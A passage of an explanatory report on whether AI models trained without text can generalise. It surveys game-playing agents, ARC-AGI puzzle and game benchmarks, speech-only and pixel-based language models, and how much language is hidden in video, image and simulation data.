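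*REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner text-free result. It starts with a method that requires no training. Given a few expert demonstrations of a new game, the method finds the recorded moment most like the present one and repeats the expert's action. It matched or beat leading generalist agents across a wide range of games and robot tasks.

REGENT combines copying with a trained network. It chooses its action from the mixture

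w × (copied action) + (1 − w) × (network's action), with w = e^(−10d)

where d is the distance between the present moment and the closest recorded one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If d is 0.02, copying gets 82% of the weight. If d is 0.3, it gets 5% and the network mostly decides.

One version of REGENT trained on 12 of the 16 Procgen games, using only images and actions. It could then play Procgen games it had never seen after being given a few demonstrations, with no change to its parameters, and it did much better than an earlier model almost three times its size. This is real transfer to new games with essentially no exposure to language. But the demonstrations supplied much of the necessary knowledge, and pure copying also succeeded, so a good score in a new game doesn't always require much understanding.

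### What language models add

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can follow instructions in many commercial games, including some it didn't train on. It is built on Gemini, so it starts with what Gemini learned from text. If it builds a shelter before nightfall in a new survival game, it may be using what Gemini learned from web pages about survival games.

*PlayCraft* (2026) describes the same advantage in agents based on models such as GPT-6. These agents bring knowledge of genres, controls and conventions to a new game, work out its mechanics from the screen, test ideas about its rules and use what they learn in later attempts. AdA also tests ideas and remembers the results, but only in XLand. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark now tests language-trained models on unfamiliar games without instructions.

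Luo, Li and colleagues also report that four agents based on Gemini 4 finished Minecraft on the Easy setting in about 27 hours. The agents controlled the game by writing 2,783 short programs instead of using a keyboard and mouse, so the result shows more about planning than about physical control.

Several other agents from 2026 have been tested on tasks new to them. Gamer learned from about 2,400 hours of play, then from instructions and practice in the game *Honkai: Star Rail*. Game2Player trained a model on web games that an AI agent had adapted into 568 practice environments. A third project trained a smaller model to imitate simple rule-based players in two or three browser games, then tested it in two others, GeoDash and Doodle Jump. The figures below come from Luo, Li and colleagues, except NitroGen's.

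| System | New task | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| NitroGen | A new game, after fine-tuning | 10% to 25% relative gain on average | Same network trained on that game alone |
| Imitation model | First task in GeoDash and Doodle Jump | 26 and 24 successes in 30 | At most 19 and 12 |
| Imitation model | Progress on a longer task in each | 58.0% and 39.4% | 59.6% and 24.3% |
| Game2Player | GameWorld, a separate benchmark | 53.1% progress | 30.0% before this training |
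| Gamer | Two new side quests in a familiar game | 80.0% and 83.6% | 34.4% and 47.9% before practice with rewards |

The imitation model is the best example of transfer to completely new games, but its advantage disappeared on the longer GeoDash task. Gamer's high scores are for new quests in a game it had trained on extensively. The models in the last four rows have between 4 and 9 billion parameters, and at least Gamer learned from written instructions. None of these results is good evidence about what an agent could learn without text.

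Language models do worse when a game keeps running while they think. On four benchmarks, this lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 34.5 points, to 17.6. An early version of Gamer, which responds much faster, lost only 4.4 points and scored 29.5. A small model trained on gameplay can therefore play better when speed matters, even with much less knowledge.

### Widening the space of tasks

If agents can't learn what the generator leaves out, one way to improve the generator is to let it invent the rules. Risi and Togelius describe a system that started with dozens of known board games, including checkers and Connect Four, recombined their rules, and tested each new game by having a computer play it. It rejected games that often ended in a draw or whose winner was obvious early on. One of its inventions, Yavalath, was good enough to sell commercially. However, the system could only produce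 games that its rule-writing language could describe, so its programmers' choices still limited what it could invent.

Another approach is to generate environments in response to the agent's mistakes. XLand's filters choose among tasks that already exist, whereas Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, propose changing the environment itself. Their system works on simulated apartments in which an agent has to find something, such as the fridge:

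1. The agent walks through the apartment, and the system draws its path on a map.
2. A language model examines the map and identifies problems, such as the agent passing too close to the furniture.
3. A second request to the model selects an object and proposes moving or turning it, perhaps to make a passage narrower.
4. A program stops the object before it runs into anything else.
5. The model sees the new map and proposes another change.

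After several changes, the agent would train in the new apartment and the cycle would start again. Yeo and colleagues have shown that the system can produce sensible apartments, but they haven't yet trained an agent in them. They also found that the language model sometimes misjudged the effect of moving furniture. Even if the method works, it will only find better apartments for practicing navigation, not add a new kind of task. Other projects have language models write entire environments and reward functions, which brings language back into the training process.

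Google DeepMind's Genie 3 could widen the space much more. It turns a written prompt into a world that an agent can move through, so a designer can ask for a flooded warehouse or a mountain path without building either. DeepMind has already placed SIMA 2 in such worlds. But Genie 3 has several drawbacks for training. Yeo and colleagues chose a conventional simulator because prompting such systems doesn't give precise control over a scene. An agent may also learn to exploit mistakes in the generated physics. And a generated world doesn't come with a score, so someone or something, most likely a language model, has to judge whether the agent has succeeded.

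### Has any agent transferred outside its family of worlds?

The best evidence that they do comes from a robot hand. Risi and Togelius describe how OpenAI trained a network entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube, then used it to control a real hand. As the network improved, the simulation became more varied. For example, the cube's size was fixed at 5.7 centimeters at first and later ranged from 5.47 to 6.13. With enough variation, the real world became one more variant that the network could adapt to, and the network sometimes succeeded there. The transfer from simulation to reality is impressive, but the task was the same in both.

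XLand's agents could play hide and seek and capture the flag without having practiced either, but the arena and controls were the same as in training, and the goals were built from familiar statements. REGENT could play new games, but they came from the same benchmark as its training games, and it had demonstrations to follow.

A study by Zhang and colleagues, summarized by Luo, Li and colleagues, helps explain the limits of transfer. The researchers trained game-playing models in 120 configurations, varying the amount of data, the variety of worlds and model size. Early in training, the models improved across many worlds as they learned to use the controls. Later gains were limited to the training worlds and similar ones. Training on a greater variety of worlds improved performance on related worlds, but much less on distant ones.

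On this evidence, no agent trained across generated games has mastered a task unlike its training in both setting and goal. Hardly anyone has tested this, partly because the agents can't take most other tests. AdA takes images of its arena and a goal in XLand's code as input, so it can't be given a number puzzle. Its failure with an unfamiliar tool, in an arena it knew well, is a reason to doubt that it would do well on such a puzzle even if it could be given one.

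AdA's most general skill is experimenting and remembering what worked, which would be useful almost anywhere. Designers could extend this skill to more abstract subjects by adding them to the task generator. For mathematics, a program could generate theorems as easily as mazes, and a computer could check the agent's proofs and supply the reward. But the agent would then learn from formal symbols, which count as language.

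## How do models without text score on general tests that use no words?

Like other models without text, AdA, the XLand agent, can't take most tests. Any such model scores zero on a written exam whatever it can do, so a legal threshold based on written tests would miss its abilities.

An exam with pictures can still require text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows models a picture of coffee mugs but asks in words how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. It also leaves out tasks that call for an image as the answer, so that the answers are text that can be graded objectively.

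A test for a text-free model has to present the task and accept the answer without words. The best-known tests of this kind are the three ARC-AGI benchmarks. François Chollet created the first in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series.

### Puzzles made of colored squares

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has a few pairs of grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker gets a new input and has to draw the output. *EasyARC* (2025) compares the format to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out the missing figure in a pattern. Real ARC grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, but a small invented puzzle works the same way:

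```
             Input         Output

Example 1    . . . . .     . . . . .
             R . . # .     R R R # .

Example 2    B . # . .     B B # . .
             . . . . .     . . . . .

Test         . . . . .     ?
             Y . . . #
```

R, B and Y are red, blue and yellow squares, # is a gray square and dots are empty squares. After the first example, the rule could be "add two red squares." The second example adds one blue square, which rules that out. "The color spreads to the right until it reaches gray" fits both examples, so the answer to the test has three new yellow squares.

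Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help. The solver does need some basic ideas, such as that objects can move and walls can block them. Chollet limits the puzzles to ideas like these, which developmental psychologists call core knowledge.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The puzzles follow from Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Roughly, a system's intelligence is the average, over a range of tasks, of

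(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalizing is harder the more a task differs from what the system has seen before. Suppose two models each solve 80% of a set of puzzles, one after practicing on a thousand puzzles and the other after practicing on a million. The first is far more intelligent by this definition.

### Small models that learned only from puzzles

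In 2025, several small models did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1 without learning from any text. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, scored 40.3%, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified that model into the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters.

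The Tiny Recursive Model improves a draft. For a puzzle x, it keeps a current answer y and a list of numbers z that serves as working memory. It repeats two updates:

z ← f(x, y, z), several times

y ← f(y, z), once

Both use the same network f. The model goes through this cycle up to 16 times, so it has a chance to correct mistakes in earlier drafts. In the invented puzzle, an early draft might run the yellow over the gray square, and a later draft might stop the yellow at the square.

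ARC Prize describes CompressARC as a network of 76,000 parameters that starts from random values and trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes. It searches for a short description of that puzzle, on the principle that the shortest description is likely to contain the rule. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) from scratch in an hour and a half.

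| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3% | |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's transformer | | 44% | 7% |

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats each puzzle as turning one image into another. It reports that a model far smaller than most language models achieved results competitive with other recent methods.

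When the Tiny Recursive Model came out, it beat much larger language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, at finding a hidden rule from two or three examples. Language models have since overtaken it. But finding such rules is abstract reasoning, and it learned to do this without language data, which is evidence against the view that all abstract reasoning requires such data.

### Why a high puzzle score can still be narrow

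The small models learned a single family of puzzles. Vakde points out that every concept needed in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. A model that has learned spreading, reflecting and counting from the training set can solve many new puzzles by recombining these concepts. Such a model is like the agent that could find the red key in any maze.

The low scores on ARC-AGI-2 are good evidence that little of the skill transfers. This second benchmark, released in March 2025, keeps the colored grids but often requires several steps or rules that depend on one another. A typical puzzle takes people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but 8% on ARC-AGI-2, even though both use the format it was designed for.

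Vakde's transformer also handles new puzzles differently from a person. It trains on the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, with only the test answers hidden, and learns a separate code for each puzzle. This is a legitimate way to adapt, but someone must present every new problem as pairs of grids and run the training again.

Developers can raise scores further by generating practice puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a developer can have a model write new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, for millions of puzzles if necessary. The test puzzles then resemble puzzles the model has already practiced. The foundation suspects that this has happened, deliberately or not, with leading language models. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers and correctly named the colors that ARC assigns to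 them, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colors.

Designers can also put their own knowledge into a solver. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that has no neural network and searches for rules using hand-written pattern detectors. The program scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Its designers deserve much of the credit, as with ZWM's procedures for extracting answers from a video model.

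By December 2026, the second benchmark was nearly solved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Small models have also improved a great deal, with a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reaching 35.69% on the public leaderboard. But "from scratch" means only that the model's parameters started at random values, so its training data may still have included text.

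### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors and has a few controls, which may include five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys or flowers, and nothing in them explains what the controls do or how to win.

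Players have to experiment. In a hypothetical game, pressing a key might move a blue square, touching a wall might turn the square green, and the square might pass through a gap only when it is green. The first level is easy enough to teach the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The scoring rewards learning with few actions, which is how the foundation puts Chollet's definition into practice. For each level, the score is

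(h / a)²

where h is a typical number of actions for people who finished the level and a is the number the AI took. If people needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, it gets 25%. If it needed 100, it gets 1%. There is a cap slightly above 100%, and later levels count for more. The formula covers only actions taken inside the game, so a model's years' worth of reading costs it nothing, even though Chollet's full definition would count it.

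The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. The claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people finished each one, and an average person would score lower.

### The scores in late 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, leading language models scored below 1% on it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one common failure in which models were right about the local effect of an action but wrong about how the whole game worked. Within nine months of the launch, scores were far higher. The latest figures in the table come from Faisal, and the earlier ones from *ARC-AGI-3*.

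| System | Trained on text? | When | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | No | August 2025 preview | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | No | August 2025 preview | 6.71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Yes | December 2026 | 49.8%, or 97.5% with its own memory features |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | December 2026 | 70.3%, or 100% with its own memory features |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | December 2026 | 81.2% |

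The scores of the two text-free agents, StochasticGoose and Blind Squirrel, aren't comparable with the others, although they appear better than Claude Opus 4.6's. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the preview had only three hidden games and ranked agents by levels completed, using the number of actions only to break ties. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game. StochasticGoose learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and Blind Squirrel built a map of the states it had seen. Both then tried as many possibilities as they could.

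Under the 2026 rules, an agent's score drops sharply if it takes many more actions than people do. If people finish a level in 50 actions and an agent takes 5,000, its score under the formula is 0.01%. In practice, it would score zero, because the official test stops an agent at five times the number of actions people take, which is 250 here.

Memory makes a big difference to how language models score on ARC-AGI-3. The official set-up lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under that set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it as the game went on.

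The score of GPT-6 Astra, released before GPT-6.2 Astra, rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with such features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 plus a small bonus for finishing.

These results are evidence against the idea that training on language produces only skill with words. The games contain no language, yet the models that play them best learned mainly from it. GPT-6 Astra also made up its own shorthand to keep track of the games. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record a planned sequence of changes to colored mechanisms.

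*ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models that can't reason step by step before answering still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Predicting text evidently wasn't enough by itself, and language may have helped more by letting models work through a problem than by supplying facts. A model without text would need another way to do this, perhaps using imagined pictures or a notation of its own.

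The comparison between text-free and language-trained systems is still very unequal. StochasticGoose was a small entry in a month-long contest, while companies have spent billions of dollars on language models. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, but its win isn't clear evidence for text-free systems. ARC Prize says the team's leading entry in June was a small language model that played by writing Python programs.

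### Where language-trained models fail to see

Vision is a natural place to look for weaknesses in models trained mostly on language. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average was 85.8% when a group of four similar questions counted as correct only if the model answered all four correctly on every repeated attempt. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

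That figure is limited evidence. Kelly and colleagues deliberately selected for failures, keeping a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong. The share of visual errors also depends on how many visual questions the exam contains and how hard they are. Since every model in the study had learned from a lot of text, the exam can't show whether less text would have helped.

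Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. If a model has failed to notice the steam above a mug, reasoning for longer won't supply that detail. Similarly, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual questions to misperceiving the picture, 41% to failing to infer something out of view, and only 5% to faulty logic.

Some visual tasks require looking at a picture repeatedly, for example to count its separate regions. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 such tasks (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. In *FlowBench* (2026), however, GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and people 87.2% on questions about which of several objects were closer together. The people and models answered different sets of questions, so the paper calls the comparison indicative.

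Current models are therefore uneven at visual tasks, and more reasoning in words can't easily fix their mistakes. This is a good argument for training on more video. A language model answered questions about videos better with V-JEPA 2's encoder than with either of two encoders trained with captions. None of this is evidence that a model with no text would be more capable overall, because no such model has taken these exams, and none could read the questions.

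### What a fair test would require

A fair test would give text-free and language-trained models the same information. ARC-AGI-3 comes close, but the language models tested on it receive a short written prompt that includes "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." A text-free agent would have to learn this from rewards or examples. The simplest solution is to leave out the prompt and give every system the same wordless examples.

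Examples can convey an abstract concept without words. Suppose a tester puts groups of 2, 3, 5 and 7 pebbles on a red tray and groups of 4, 6, 8 and 9 on a blue one, then hands over groups of 21 and 23. Only the blue groups can form a rectangle with at least two rows and two columns. A model that puts 21 on the blue tray and 23 on the red one has probably found the prime numbers without knowing a word or a numeral. The rule "odd numbers go on red" would fail because 2 is on the red tray and 9 is on the blue one.

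A model might also fail because it can't see the pebbles clearly or can respond only by moving a robot, even if it reasons well. Testers could let each system practice the format on very easy problems, such as sorting pebbles by color, before scoring it. A model that can sort by color but not by primes has shown that it can see the pebbles and use the trays.

A broad test needs many unrelated kinds of task. It could include the pebble task, repairing an unfamiliar machine, predicting what a misinformed person will do and planning a journey with limited fuel. Outsiders should choose the tasks after training has ended, as they should in a better test of GEN-1.5. They should also record how much experience each system had, including its exposure to language, and have people take the test without instructions.

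Tests without words couldn't measure some kinds of knowledge, such as contract law. But testers could teach the model to read and measure how much instruction it needed. If it learned quickly and then did well on written exams, its earlier score of zero would have reflected a skill it lacked but could learn. If it could read the words but still couldn't follow an argument, its inability to read would not have been the only reason for the zero.

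## How much language is hidden in data that looks non-linguistic?

It is hard to record how much language a system has been exposed to. A developer can easily disclose the prompt rewriter in front of Veo 3 or the language model inside a robot controller, but other language is hidden in the data. A video of someone making soup may include a spoken recipe, a label on a tin and an uploader's title, and a model trained on captions may have selected the video from millions of others. If the kitchen is simulated, someone had to write the rule that makes the water boil.

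### How many words are in a soundtrack?

At 150 words a minute, an hour of continuous talk contains 9,000 words. If people talked throughout, a million hours of video, roughly what V-JEPA 2 trained on, would contain 9 billion words, and a billion hours would contain 9 trillion. YouTube probably holds about a billion hours. *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), a summary of the study *Dialing for Videos*, estimates that the site has more than 13 billion public videos, which would total 1.1 billion hours if the average video lasts five minutes.

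Real recordings have pauses and music. The GDELT Project's *A First Look At The Linguistic Geography* describes a machine transcription of just under 2.5 million hours of television news. Someone was speaking for 81% of the airtime, and the transcripts contain about 13.7 billion words, or 5,500 an hour. The count is rough, especially for languages written without spaces, but it suggests cutting the theoretical figure by about 40%.

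Most video probably contains less speech per hour than the news. In a hand-sorted part of the YouTube sample, nearly 30% of the videos were about video games, and some of those had no narration. Videos also share content. Suppose that, in a billion hours of video, a third of the hours have no speech, the rest have speech at the television rate, and half of that speech consists of songs and clips that appear elsewhere. Excluding those songs and clips would leave about 1.8 trillion words.

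| Source | Words |
|---|---|
| What a child hears by age three | 30 to 40 million at most |
| What a child hears by age 13 | About 100 million |
| A million hours of recordings | 5.5 to 9 billion |
| A billion hours, after the discounts above | 1.8 trillion |
| 30 trillion tokens of text | 23 trillion |

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives the first figure. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives the second, which could be anything from 50 to 200 million, and the rate of 1.3 tokens per word used in the last row. About 18,000 hours of television news contain as many words as a child hears by age 13, so any large video collection with sound contains more speech than a person hears in childhood. All the speech on YouTube would still be much less than the text available to language models.

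A model also gets less out of each word than a child does. Frank describes a child's ability at age t as

ability = constant + κ log t

where the ability minus a word's difficulty gives the log-odds that the child says the word. Doubling the child's age therefore multiplies the odds by 2^κ. If every word the child heard counted equally, κ would be 1 and the odds would double. In data on 1,841 children, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3, so the odds rose more than 1,500-fold. Small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had values near 1. Frank suggests that children speed up because their memory and processing improve and because they use familiar words to work out new ones. In *Reading Without a Reader*, a model with 160 million parameters needed about 300 billion tokens to reach 74% on a grammar test where guessing scores 50%.

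### Can a model learn language from sound alone?

In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) trained more than 50 models on recordings without transcripts. HuBERT, a network trained on unlabeled speech, turned each second of sound into 25 codes from a list of 500, and the models learned to predict the next code. The largest model had 823 million parameters, and the full dataset contained 160,000 hours of audio.

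The researchers tested each model by playing it two versions of a sentence or story and checking which one the model assigned a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Best speech-only model | Text model (6.9 billion parameters) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 61.3% | 80.0% | |
| Choosing the ending that stays on topic | 78.0% | 97.5% | 90.2% |
| Choosing the ending that makes sense | 56.7% | 76.2% | 79.9% |

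The text model was much larger, so Cuervo and Marxer also compared how fast the two kinds of model improve with more training. Before scores begin to level off, they grow roughly as C^γ, where C is the training computation. On the grammar test, γ was 0.066 for text and 0.021 for speech. An improvement that takes a text model ten times as much computation therefore takes a speech model 10^(0.066/0.021), or about 1,400 times as much. The speech model needs about 500 times as much for the same comparison on sensible endings, and 36 times as much on staying on topic. The gap between text and speech widens for larger improvements. Cuervo and Marxer consider their forecasts optimistic because the forecasts don't account for the leveling off.

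Even this dataset came partly from text. To help the models learn how stories work, the researchers had a speech synthesizer read out machine-written stories, and these recordings made up 72,000 of the 160,000 hours. The synthetic stories improved the models' ability to choose a story's ending more than the same amount of audiobook data did.

A much larger attempt at Apple had similar trouble. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues, 2026) puts the ability of existing speech-only models at the level of a three- or four-year-old. The team trained models to generate sound by removing noise, as video generators do with pictures. In their system, a second of conversation takes up 80 slices of sound, compared with about four tokens as text. Those slices also carry accent, emotion and background noise.

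The largest Apple model had 16 billion parameters and trained on tens of millions of hours of speech. It could produce expressive conversations between several speakers in several languages, but it couldn't stay coherent for long. At the television rate of about 5,500 words an hour, even 10 million hours would contain 55 billion words, hundreds of times what a child hears by 13. The model also benefited indirectly from text, because it received its context through Whisper, a network trained on speech paired with text. Ramapuram and colleagues conclude that making such models bigger is impractical without a better way to represent speech, a new training method or some text.

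A little text can have a large effect. In *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on speech and its transcripts, then replaced part of the data with web text. Replacing 2.5% sharply reduced the models' error in predicting text, and replacing up to 5% did not worsen their predictions of sound. In a training run of 10 billion tokens, 2.5% is about 190 million words, roughly twice the number a child hears by age 13.

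Models can learn language from the speech in a soundtrack, but current methods do so very inefficiently. A video model that also has to predict pictures would probably learn even less language from the same speech. Better methods could change that, since children learn language from far less speech than current models need.

### Can a model learn to read from pictures?

Written words can reach a model as pixels. PIXEL, a model from 2023, learned from pictures of text from English Wikipedia and books. Its designers hid patches of each picture and trained it to fill them in, much as ZWM fills in video frames. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, compared PIXEL with BERT, an older language model that learned to predict missing words in similar text. One test was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative.

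| Training before and during the test task | PIXEL | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 54.0% | 78.8% |
| Earlier training kept fixed, with a simple classifier added | 66.7% | 86.1% |
| Earlier training, then the whole model adjusted | 85.9% | 92.3% |

Without pretraining, PIXEL did little better than guessing. Pretraining on pictures of text raised its score by 32 points, so it had learned something about English without receiving words as symbols. *Reading Time Modeling with Pixel-Based Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such models learn grammar and meaning.

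PIXEL learned new tasks slowly and unreliably. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT reached 76.2% after two passes through the training examples, while PIXEL stayed near chance for ten passes and reached 62.2% after 25. But once it had learned a task, PIXEL handled typing errors better than BERT, because a misspelled word still looks much like the correct one. It also did better in other languages after training on the task only in English.

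These pictures contained only clear text. Ordinary images contain less text, and it is harder to read, but there is still a lot of it. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong et al., 2025) used a language-trained model to look for text in 2 billion web images. The model found text in 50.3% of them, and charts, tables or documents in 1.3%.

The researchers then trained image models on each subset without captions, repeating images if necessary so that every model saw 2 billion examples. They compared these models with CLIP, which learned from the same images with their captions. To test an image model, they connected it to Llama 3 and asked questions about pictures.

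| Training data | Reading text and charts | General questions | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, no captions | 26.8 | 72.8 | 50.8 |
| Images containing text, no captions | 33.2 | 73.0 | 53.4 |
| Charts, tables and documents, no captions | 40.4 | 70.7 | 53.7 |
| All images with captions (CLIP) | 36.1 | 72.2 | 53.0 |

A model can therefore learn to pick out letters and the layout of a chart just by seeing many of them. These tests don't show that it can learn what the words mean in the same way, because Llama 3 supplied that part. A video model that sees shop signs and food packaging may learn to recognize common words and where they appear. It is much less likely to learn an argument, since very few frames contain one.

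### What labels and filters leave behind

Captions and task labels are the easiest language to find, because engineers store them separately from the recordings. People also use words to decide what goes into a dataset. Fan and colleagues removed the captions from their images, but the images came from a collection built for training models on captions.

Similarly, the V-JEPA 2 team chose YouTube scenes with the help of datasets that people had sorted into named categories, such as pushing or opening something. Ramapuram and colleagues used Whisper to select the 7 million hours of mostly English speech for their smaller models. A filter like this changes how often certain things appear in the training data, without teaching the model any words. This can make the model better at whatever the people who wrote the categories cared about.

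Filtering is worth noting but should carry less weight than captions, because a caption gives the model details about a particular image, such as which of two similar birds it shows, while passing a filter only indicates that the image was worth keeping.

### Knowledge without words in a simulated world

Crafter is a simple survival game in which an agent explores a two-dimensional world. An agent that sees only the picture on the screen can learn to make an iron pickaxe, but it has to work through a chain of steps:

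1. Collect wood and build a table.
2. Make a wooden pickaxe at the table and use it to collect stone.
3. Make a stone pickaxe, which can dig out iron.
4. Build a furnace, collect coal and iron, and make the iron pickaxe.

The agent earns a reward for each of 22 achievements, including several of these steps. Nobody tells it that stone is harder than wood or that smelting iron takes heat, but the game's programmer knew both and built them into the rules. If the programmer had decided that pickaxes were made from leaves, the agent would have learned that just as readily. The rewards also show which of the many things an agent could do are worth doing.

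The rules of a simulated world arguably count as language data. They are code, and a programmer could use them to teach an agent a great deal, for example by simulating a chemistry laboratory and rewarding the agent for making useful compounds. The agent would acquire knowledge that people took centuries to work out and passed on in writing.

Crafter's agents never see the code behind their world. They receive only pictures and rewards, and learn what works by trying it. If all human design counted as language, almost nothing except film of wilderness would be free of it. Footage of a real kitchen is full of human knowledge, because people put the plates near the sink and the handle on the outside of the pan. It makes more sense to say that Crafter's agents have no exposure to language, and to record separately how much people designed into their world.

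Language can also enter through a language model that takes part in the training. In *EnvGen*, Zala, Cho and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write settings for the game Crafter, such as the terrain and the tools an agent starts with. After each round of practice, they told GPT-4 how often the agent had succeeded at each achievement, and GPT-4 wrote new settings to help the agent practice the weak ones. The agent had about 4 million parameters and saw only the screen.

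| Training | Calls to a language model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | None | 15.5% |
| Twice as much practice in the ordinary game | None | 26.4% |
| The same extra practice, partly in GPT-4's worlds | 4 | 32.2% |
| People | | 50.5% |

The extra practice accounts for 11 points of the improvement and GPT-4's worlds for about 6. Those worlds made late steps in the chain easier to reach, for instance by starting the agent with some of the tools. GPT-4 used what it had learned from text to plan the worlds, but it could pass on very little else in only four calls.

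Another system in the same comparison queried a language model about 5 million times to produce rewards. At just one bit per answer, the answers would add up to 625 kilobytes, about as much as a long novel. A reward like this is a kind of label, because it gives the agent a language-trained model's rating of a particular action. It should count as supplied language, even though the agent sees no words. Despite the extra queries, this agent earned less than half as much reward in the game as the one trained with EnvGen.

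### How to clean a corpus, and what it costs

Dropping the soundtrack is the simplest step, and it removes all audible speech. It leaves subtitles, lip movements and sign language, which is a complete language that a camera can record. Dropping the soundtrack also removes useful sounds, such as a glass breaking or a motor straining. An engineer could try to delete only the speech, but a detector that caught 99% of it would still leave about 55 million words in a million hours of television news, which is more than a three-year-old has heard.

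V-JEPA 2 and BabyZWM learned without sound, but neither project trained an otherwise identical model with sound, so the effect of leaving it out is unknown.

Removing visible writing is much harder. Deleting every image with text would discard half of Fan and colleagues' collection, mostly images of streets, shops, packaging and screens. An even larger share of video would be lost, because a single label can rule out a whole clip. Blurring the words would keep the rest of the scene, but the blur would still show where people put writing. Both methods need a detector, which will miss small, faint or handwritten words and unfamiliar scripts. If it missed 1% of the billion or so images with text, about 10 million would remain. The detector would probably also be a language-trained model, as it was for Fan and colleagues, so language would still influence which data is selected.

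Removing captions from training seems to do less harm than one might expect. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, it lowered the average score of models with 2 billion parameters from 53.0 to 50.8. From 5 billion parameters upward, models trained without captions did slightly better than those trained with them. The largest model trained without captions also matched a leading caption-trained model at naming the main object in a photo (86.5% against 86.4%). V-JEPA 2's weaker score on that task may therefore be due more to its training data than to the lack of captions.

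The choices people made using labels remain in the data after the labels are deleted. In robot data, for example, a recording often starts and stops where one named task begins and ends, so its boundaries carry information about how people divide up the work. To remove these traces, engineers would have to use continuous recordings and choose clips at random. Random selection might not hurt results much, since filtering the data made only a small difference in V-JEPA 2. Engineers would also need to replace any component trained on captions or transcripts, such as the image encoder in NitroGen, because cleaning the new data doesn't remove what the component learned earlier.

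These losses all concern seeing and moving. Nobody seems to have cleaned a large corpus in all of these ways, trained a model on it and tested that model on abstract problems. Fan and colleagues trained a model on the half of their images that contain writing. Training the same model on the other half would be a first step, and inexpensive by the field's standards. The model's reading score would almost certainly fall, and the experiment would show whether its other scores fall too.

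## Should a model trained without text be exempt from a halt on frontier training?

A regulator who wanted to exempt text-free models from a halt would need a good reason, and would also have to decide how much hidden language to allow in the training data, because almost every large collection of recordings contains some. No government has adopted a halt, but campaigners have drafted some, and European Union law already distinguishes general-purpose models from others.

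### Law, guidance and proposals

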